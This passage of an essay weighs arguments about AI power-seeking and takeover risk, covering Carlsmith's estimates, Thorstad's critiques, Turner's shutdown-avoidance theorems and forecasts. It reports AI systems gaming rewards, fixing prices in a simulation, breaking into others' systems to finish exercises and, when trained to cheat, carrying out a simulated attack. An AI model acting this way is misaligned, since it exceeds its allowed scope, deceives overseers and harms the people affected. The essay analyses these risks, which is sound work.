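| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Both figures are for a permanent loss of human power, whether or not everyone dies.

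The progress of 2026 is mainly relevant to the first two steps. If the incentives are now treated as certain and the chance that people can build such systems is put at 95%, Carlsmith's other figures give an overall estimate of about 9%. Lowering the chance that misaligned systems seek power to 10%, and the chance that humanity loses power as a result to 10%, brings the estimate under 0.4%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how the systems will behave.

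The usual reason to expect AI systems to seek power is instrumental convergence. Whatever its task, a system can't finish if someone switches it off, and it can usually do more with more money and computers. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this reasoning isn't enough to show that AI will cause a catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that a case for catastrophe must show that AI will value power so far above everything else that it will disempower humanity to get it.

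Defenders of the argument point to cases where training went wrong. Thorstad mentions an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, which put a bucket over its head, and another trained to open chests with keys, which began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He answers that these were very simple systems, and that language models have a good grasp of morality, so they are less likely to take a badly worded goal literally. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible reasons.

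The test is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a moral question may not predict what it does during a task. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a simulated business, although it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical. But Thorstad's main point still holds. In the 2026 incidents, the models broke into other people's systems to complete an exercise. None of them tried to gain power for any other purpose, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they would have sacrificed humanity to finish the exercise.

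Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to prove that power-seeking is the norm. Their theorems count the goals a system could have. Suppose a system can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among 100 others. If it ranks the 101 outcomes in a random order, the chance that its favourite requires staying on is 100 in 101. In this sense, under most goals a system does best by keeping its options open, and so by avoiding shutdown.

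Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one describes the choices. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the system can never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and staying on still leads to 100 outcomes, ten of every eleven rankings favour Dreamland. So either offering an AI Dreamland would make it safe, which is hard to believe, or counting possible goals is a poor way to predict what a system will do. Engineers also train systems towards particular goals rather than drawing goals at random, and avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity.

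These are strong objections to the theorems, but they don't show that AI is safe. A system might resist shutdown because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks, regardless of whether most possible goals would favour resisting. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments don't establish their conclusion. His objections also don't address people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with an engineered disease, since that danger doesn't depend on the AI system having goals of its own.

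### Forecasts

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training AI from human feedback, is much more worried. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His reason is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and they are learning to cheat the grading.

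Anthropic has some evidence for the mechanism. It simulated an earlier attack that involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and gave models a task they could not complete honestly. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. So a habit of cheating can lead to more dangerous behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a habit, or that the habit would lead to a takeover.

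Larger panels have expected slower progress. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. A takeover might not require AI that capable in every occupation, so these dates don't strictly contradict Christiano, but few people who accept them would expect a takeover by 2029.

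The institute polled the panel in April and May, before Anthropic disclosed the break-ins and METR published its latest figures. Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress before. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. The tournament's median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Nobody can have a track record at predicting extinction, so both figures are speculative. But a 0.38% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and it is far higher than the minute probabilities that Gebru found ridiculous.
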